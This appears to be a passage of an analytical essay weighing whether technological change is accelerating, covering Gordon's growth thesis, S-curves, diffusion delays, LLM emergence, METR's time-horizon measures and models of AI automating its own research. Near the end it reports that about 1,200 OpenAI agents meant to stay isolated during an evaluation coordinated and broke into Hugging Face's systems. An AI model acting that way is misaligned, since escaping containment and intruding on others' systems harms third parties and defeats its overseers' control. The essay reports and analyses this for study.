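The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known case that the largest changes in daily life have already happened. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed almost everything an American household did. In 1870 most families carried water into the house and waste out of it, burned wood or coal for heat and travelled no faster than a horse or a train. By 1970 most had running water, electricity, a car, a telephone and antibiotics. He says progress since then has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information technology.

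In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers whether they would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the computers of 2002, or have every invention of the following decade, including the smartphone, but give up the plumbing. He expected almost everyone to keep the plumbing.

Many of these changes can also happen only once. Cities that replaced horses with motor vehicles, for example, cannot do so again. This is a reason to expect a burst of change that fades, however quickly inventors work.

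Gordon's figures show the same pattern, with American output per hour growing by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Critics usually object that official statistics undercount the benefits of digital technology, much of which is free. Gordon replies that the statistics undercounted earlier benefits even more, because they gave almost no value to clean water or to children surviving infancy. His reply is convincing for the United States, but in China, where most people were still farming in 1970, daily life has changed far more since then than in the decades before. Gordon's special century describes the United States, and other countries went through their periods of greatest change at other times.

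The latest data are better than Gordon expected. According to The Tribune, output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Single-quarter figures are unreliable, and statisticians had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, as the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also reports. Growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

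Growth in output per hour has risen to 2.2%, leaving output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But growth remains below Gordon's figure for 1920 to 1970, which uses a slightly different measure. The faster growth could be the start of a larger break than electricity and the car, but it isn't yet evidence of one.

### When one technology levels off

According to ITIF, the number of motor vehicles registered in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. It doubled every 2.3 years on average, almost as fast as Moore's law. At that pace, Americans would have owned a billion vehicles before 1940. They own a little under 300 million today, because the market filled up. Growth that levels off in this way forms an S-curve, which is common for single technologies and at least roughly follows the logistic formula.

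Ray Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains his argument that a successor replaces each one, producing a "cascade of S-curves" that adds up to exponential growth. His best example is computing, where electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while the price of a calculation kept falling. His argument also fits what happened after the speed of a single processor stopped rising quickly in about 2005, when parallel chips, including the ones Nvidia built for games, provided much of the growth in computing power.

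But the cascade produces steady exponential growth only if successors arrive at equal intervals and bring equal improvements. Suppose each technology can reach ten times the performance of the last, and a successor takes over every 20 years. Performance then grows by about 12% a year on average. If successors take 30 years to arrive, growth drops to 8%, and if they arrive on time but offer only a threefold improvement, it drops to under 6%. The smooth curve follows from assuming regular timing and improvements, so it can't be the reason to expect them.

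In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that technology accelerates because "each advance makes it easier to design the next stage of its own evolution". Better computers do help engineers design better computers, but progress in chips has still become harder overall, with each doubling in density needing more researchers than the last. In a review of the book, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) objects that Kurzweil neglects physical and energy limits, which could slow or stop exponential growth.

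Computing is also a favourable example, because we already know that new technologies arrived to succeed its old ones. The same kind of graph for passenger travel, drawn in 1960, would have shown horses giving way to trains, propeller aircraft and jets, and suggested something faster by 1980. Concorde did arrive, but it stopped flying in 2003, and airliners today cruise no faster than the first big jets. Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, but too few people would pay for them because they used so much fuel and made so much noise.

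To show that a successor will arrive in time, forecasters would need to identify it before the old technology stalls. It should already work, have room to improve before it reaches a known physical limit, and attract buyers while it is still expensive. Even then, this evidence would support a forecast for that technology alone. To support the general claim that successors always arrive, they would need to choose a set of technologies without knowing how each turned out, and count the failures as well as the successes.

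Assuming that growth will soon level off is no safer. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that use would level off at about 72% of Americans. Fisher and Severini put the current figure at around 92%. A percentage can't exceed 100, so an S-curve suits it, but technology as a whole has no obvious maximum.

Fisher and Severini describe the possible futures in terms of bottlenecks, which are problems that hold back everything that depends on solving them. If innovations overcome bottlenecks faster than new ones appear, progress accelerates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if new bottlenecks appear faster than innovations overcome them, it stagnates. This states the disagreement clearly, but it can't settle which case applies because nobody can count future bottlenecks.

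### From invention to use

A technology changes how people live only when they use it. "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delay has shortened from more than a century for steamships to less than 20 years for personal computers.

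This is some of the best evidence that change has sped up, because the dates don't depend on anyone's list of turning points. ITIF offers a partly different explanation. When most people were poor, they had to wait years to afford a telephone, whereas most Americans can now buy a new device fairly soon after it appears. Some older technologies also spread quickly. Radio went from 10% of American households to 68% between 1925 and 1935.

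Shrinking delays between invention and widespread use can make breaks come faster even when inventions don't. Suppose inventors produce one major technology every 50 years, in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950, and the delays are 120, 90, 60 and 30 years. The technologies then reach most people in 1920, 1940, 1960 and 1980, only 20 years apart. People living through these arrivals might conclude that invention had sped up. But the delay can't fall below zero, and once it stops shrinking, the arrivals are 50 years apart again.

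In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri separated how soon a country adopts a technology from how much it eventually uses it. A country might get its first telephones early and still have few of them per person decades later. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. In their model, these two changes account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

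A technology can arrive everywhere sooner and still change life much less in some places than in others, so earlier arrival alone does not show that breaks now reach further.

The British historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most histories of technology are really histories of invention and misjudge which technologies matter. Steam power, for instance, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, though people associate it with the earlier date. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses. Bicycles, corrugated iron and sewing machines changed life for huge numbers of people but rarely appear on lists of milestones.

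Edgerton also insists on comparing a technology with the best alternative. If Americans had never built railways, they would have used more canals and wagons. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that this would have reduced their output in 1890 by only a few per cent. Critics dispute his figure, but the comparison is the right one, because measuring everything that trains carried would greatly overstate what the railway added.

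Ranking technologies by how widely they are used also has a weakness, since a common object need not have changed society in kind. Nuclear weapons are the clearest counterexample to such a ranking, because armies have used them in only one war, yet they transformed relations between states. Edgerton's argument is therefore better as a warning against dating breaks by when technologies were invented than as a rule for ranking breaks.

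### Earlier claims to live in the largest break

People have announced a break greater than the Industrial Revolution before, and ITIF has collected some of the announcements. They can serve as a test of how well people judge such things from the inside:

- Henry Adams, after seeing the electric dynamos in Paris in 1900, wrote that "forces totally new" had broken his "historical neck".
- The futurist Alvin Toffler wrote in 1970 that the current change was probably "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution".
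- Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued in 2014 that computers had begun a "second machine age", in which doublings come much faster than they did for earlier technologies.
- The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that current change had roughly 3,000 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, by multiplying a tenfold increase in speed by a 300-fold increase in scale.

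Adams's forecast held up well. The next quarter-century brought the 22 million motor vehicles, and the output of American electric utilities rose more than thirtyfold between 1902 and 1926. Toffler's timing was very poor, because he wrote just before American productivity growth slowed. By Kurzweil's rule, the 25 years after 2001 should have contained about 67 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Output per hour has grown more slowly on average since 2001 than it did around 2000, so by that measure those 25 years contained less than 25 years of progress. Kurzweil could answer that he meant technology, not output, but then his 20,000 years of progress would be little guide to how people will live.

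Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claims are harder to judge. Productivity growth was slow for the rest of the decade but has since improved, and new technologies often take time to show results. American factories, for example, needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors. McKinsey's figure can't be tested because it has no unit of impact.

The archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw makes a similar claim in *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point* (2019), where he calls the present a "mega-mega-tipping point", one of the three most consequential in human history. The other two are the mastery of matter, which took a couple of million years, and the use of fossil energy, which took about two centuries. He bases his claim about the present partly on Moore's law. He offers a better mechanism than most, which is that machines can now process information semi-independently of people for the first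 time. But Moore's law describes only the growth of processing power, and he needs to show that this growth has changed human life more than fossil fuel has.

ITIF campaigns for policies that favour innovation, and argues in the article that belief in unprecedented change encourages "Neo-Luddite" opposition to technology. It therefore has a motive to make the present look ordinary. Some of its evidence is also careless. It lists biometrics among technologies that had failed to spread after two decades, although millions of people were by then unlocking their phones with a fingerprint. It also gives no examples of people who dismissed a change that turned out to be enormous, so the claims it collects can't show how often people misjudge the scale of change overall.

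Past false alarms don't refute a present claim, as one could reply to ITIF, but they do show that an announcement itself is weak evidence of a real break. Suppose an exceptional break occurs in one decade out of ten, and someone announces one in every such decade and in 90% of the others. Hearing an announcement then raises the probability of a real break only from 10% to 11%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones give a similar result.

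A new claim therefore needs evidence that the earlier ones lacked, such as sustained growth in output per hour well above the 1920 to 1970 rate, which neither Toffler nor Kurzweil could have cited. The speed of the newest machine is not enough, because every writer on the list who relied on a technology could have cited something similar.

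## Whether AI marks a change of scale

Rundle gives LLMs as his example of a possible meta-break. A change of scale could appear inside the models, in how fast companies improve them, or in the society that uses them. Any one of these can change a great deal while the others change little.

### Whether larger models gain abilities suddenly

Developers scale up an LLM by giving it more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and by training it on more text with more computing power. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large models had some abilities that small models lacked, and that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the small models' scores. They called these abilities emergent. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according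 to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025).

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that such jumps may come from the way models are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the model's chance of getting each word or digit right changes smoothly. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the mark with probability p¹⁰.

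| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

The top row rises in equal steps, while the bottom row stays near zero and then shoots up.

The same arithmetic flattens the jump in addition scores. If every answer has three digits, the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% imply that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. Single-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so improvement slowed where the test score rose most. Real answers sometimes have four digits and real errors aren't independent, but there is still no clear jump after accounting for either complication.

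The jump still matters despite Schaeffer's argument. A calculator that gets one digit in five wrong is useless, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right one for users. Napoleon's cavalry is a similar case, in which a gradual shift in strength abruptly changed who won.

Some jumps also remain when a smoother score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at several stages of training on multiple-choice exams and compared their scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both accuracy and the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. As in the random network, growth begins at a sharp threshold even if it is gradual afterward.

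Chance can also make progress look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers that differed only in their random starting settings. The results fell into a good cluster and a bad one, even on a continuous measure. If 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average improves smoothly, but a developer who trains only one model of each size may well see a sudden breakthrough. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These models were small, so the result may not carry over to commercial ones.

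Krakauer and colleagues think the test of emergence is whether a new and shorter description of the system becomes possible, not whether a property appears suddenly. Engineers, for instance, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. An emergent property can develop gradually, as fixed handedness does in Anderson's molecules. Abilities can also appear suddenly without being emergent. A computer program may not work at all without its last loop, then work as soon as the loop is added.

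Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of reorganisation inside the network, such as compressed internal models of whatever the text describes. One possible example comes from a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. A later study described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics", closer to a collection of rules of thumb than to a compressed model. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which tasks LLMs can master just by growing and which require a new internal structure.

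Each generation of models can do more than the last, which is enough for the trend reading of "meta-break", but the same would have been true of pocket calculators. The departure reading requires a smooth measure to leave the curve that smaller models predict, at a size or loss named beforehand. The studies of loss and of small models come closest to meeting this requirement, but they identified their thresholds only after seeing the results.

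### How fast the systems are improving

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a measure that covers both weak and strong models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a person a second to research problems that experts work on for eight hours. METR ranked the tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

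METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) likewise estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

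METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so a steady gain in points reflects exponential growth in computing power. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's figures to September 2026 give a rate of 14 points a year. The public record therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, followed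 by a fairly steady rise.

In November 2026 METR reported an acceleration in AI progress at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

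METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but that anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

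Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which gave it a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

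Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. If the estimate is right, it is a departure from AI's earlier trend that specialists didn't expect. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

However, the evidence depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. A jump and a faster rate look alike at first, but it would become clear over the next year or so which had occurred, because after a jump progress would continue at the old rate.

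### AI that does AI research

In Arena, Rundle calls the new technology "genuinely accelerationist in its capacity to build levels of transformation", because LLMs could take over coding and then project management. If they also take over AI research, they could create a feedback loop much like the one between population and ideas, except that the population would grow by copying software instead of having children.

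*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, and this larger workforce produces still better systems. The loop could trigger an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They regard such an explosion as a real possibility and call it "a qualitative shift" from the rapid but mostly steady progress of recent years.

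According to Anthropic's figures, AI did 1% of the company's research work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. That share does not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast.

AI also helps people with the rest, so the true figure should be higher. Before METR's study, Anthropic estimated its overall speed-up at at least 1.5 times, and then at 1.7 times. In informal polls, its employees gave a much higher figure for their own productivity, around 12 times what it would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The overall speed-up can be smaller than the individual one because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

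Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop could keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. Their condition multiplies three factors:

return to research × research gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The first factor is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second is the proportion by which research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch's index. The third is how much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient, meaning they need less computing power to reach the same level.

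Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at 1 and the third at about 6.5, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product exceeds 1 only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. At that rate, 4.5 points would nearly double research effort, which would double efficiency again, and the loop would sustain itself.

They estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers have since reported working four times as fast, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency once leads to further gains of 47%, then 24%, then 13%, so the loop amplifies progress but fades. Engineers would have had to become more than nine times as fast over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

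The conclusion is sensitive to the first factor, the return. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. A return of 1.2 lowers the threshold from 15% per point to about 13%, and a return of 1.9 lowers it to about 8%, slightly below the estimated gain. The loop could already be strong enough if the highest return and the fourfold gain were both right, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

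Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can double the pace of progress. If each round of improvement leads to another half as large, the rounds add up to twice the first. In the model, a loop of this strength eventually doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, provided that researchers and computing power keep growing as before. Cunningham's figures imply a strength of about 0.56, which would slightly more than double the rate. METR's finding is therefore compatible with their conclusion and doesn't show that a runaway has begun. But if the loop has strengthened only recently, its full effect hasn't appeared yet, and it could now be stronger than a doubling suggests.

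Chan and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI did all the research. The outcome would then depend on the return to research, because doubling efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. With a return of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other obstacle, growth would be hyperbolic. The pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so what takes a year at today's rate would take about five weeks.

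AI progress could slow if ideas become harder to find, experiments require more computing power, good data runs out, or some tasks resist automation. Training a large model can take three months or more, which limits the pace of progress much as the length of pregnancy limits population growth. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the question.

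Progress may also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes the second ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, but further improvements to the second process can never bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, which is also where METR's evidence is strongest.

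Forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimated at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI could build its own successor without human involvement. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged that an AI system able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These forecasts rely heavily on short runs of data, several of them from a single company, and small errors in the estimated rate of acceleration change the predicted date considerably.

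METR's finding is evidence that the rate at which one developer improves its models has doubled, which is a departure on the scale of one industry. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would require that rate to keep rising while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Outsiders cannot currently observe this, because companies keep adding both and publish little about how they divide their spending. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

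### Firms, jobs and output

AI has spread through business much more slowly than it has improved. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, less than American output per hour now grows in one year.

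Executives may not notice a small effect, and those surveyed in early 2026 had little experience of the newest systems. But even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain doesn't reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of software releases rose by 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code was evidently only one of the limits on how much useful software people got.

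AI's clearest effect on employment is among the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This is serious for the people affected but, as the title indicates, not a general loss of work. Part of the recent improvement in American output per hour came before LLMs were in wide use.

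Investment is the one economic measure on which AI already looks exceptional. Chan and colleagues say that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But spending reflects what investors expect, and Koselleck's formula about experience and expectation is a reason to treat those expectations with caution.

### A century in a decade, or decades of diffusion

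MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a far larger effect. They think a century of scientific and technological progress, at the average pace of the last hundred years, will probably happen within a decade, even on conservative assumptions, and that this decade may begin before 2030.

Their argument starts from the amount of thinking that goes into research. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's summary of the paper. If AI contributed 1% as much research labour as people do, it would contribute 20% as much after one year of twentyfold growth and four times as much after two. Once AI can really substitute for human researchers, the total can rise steeply even if this growth slows and AI does not improve itself.

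The argument is weak where it assumes that more research labour will lead to faster technological progress. Research productivity has fallen as the number of human researchers has grown. A sudden increase in AI researchers would face the same difficulty, and they would also depend on laboratories, clinical trials and factories that still run at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse could correctly reply that research effort has never grown nearly so fast, but this also means that we can't use past data to estimate how much of the extra effort would be wasted.

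Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that the transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that companies build on it, the early adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. In a presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives LLMs as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. He stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

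Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires the delay between invention and widespread use to stay long for AI. Such delays have been usual for past technologies, which supports the prediction, as does the gap between coding activity and software releases. But the delays have been shrinking. People can start using a chatbot on a phone they already own, whereas electric motors paid off only after factories had been rebuilt. Delays that come from retraining staff, changing laws or establishing that a product is safe are harder to shorten in this way.

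The strongest counterargument is that AI research hardly needs diffusion. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. METR's findings at Anthropic support this, since the company's use of AI seems to have changed its pace within a year. By the time most firms had adopted one generation of AI, its developers could be several generations ahead.

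Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their thesis holds even if AI improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the systems. For example, even if a model could design a new drug in an afternoon, the drug would still have to go through trials. Chan and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology if experiments, supply chains and regulation remained slow.

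This reply is strong for drugs but weaker for anything that consists only of software. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, during an evaluation, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one outside OpenAI had to adopt the technology for it to affect them. Some risks may therefore never reach the stage at which institutions expect to control them.

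The disagreement is partly about which changes to count. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. Both sides could therefore be right for several years about the changes they count, with AI progress doubling in pace while most firms saw little change. Slow diffusion could also slow research. According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, one of the two channels that could make growth explosive is economic, because higher output funds more research, and that channel depends on customers using AI.

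A century of progress in a decade would be a tenfold acceleration. Whether that would be the largest break so far depends, again, on the measure. If growth in world output also rose tenfold, from about 3% a year to 30%, the increase of 27 percentage points would be larger than those from farming and industry combined. As a ratio, though, ten is well below Hanson's figures for either of them. On the departure reading, it would fall short of a meta-break because Hanson's series already suggests a speed-up several times larger.

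If American output per hour grew for several years at well above its 1920 to 1970 rate, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A break larger than the industrial one, as measured by Hanson's ratio, is much further off. To exceed even the lower figure for industry's speed-up, a factor of 40, the world economy would have to double in less than seven months, compared with about 23 years at present.
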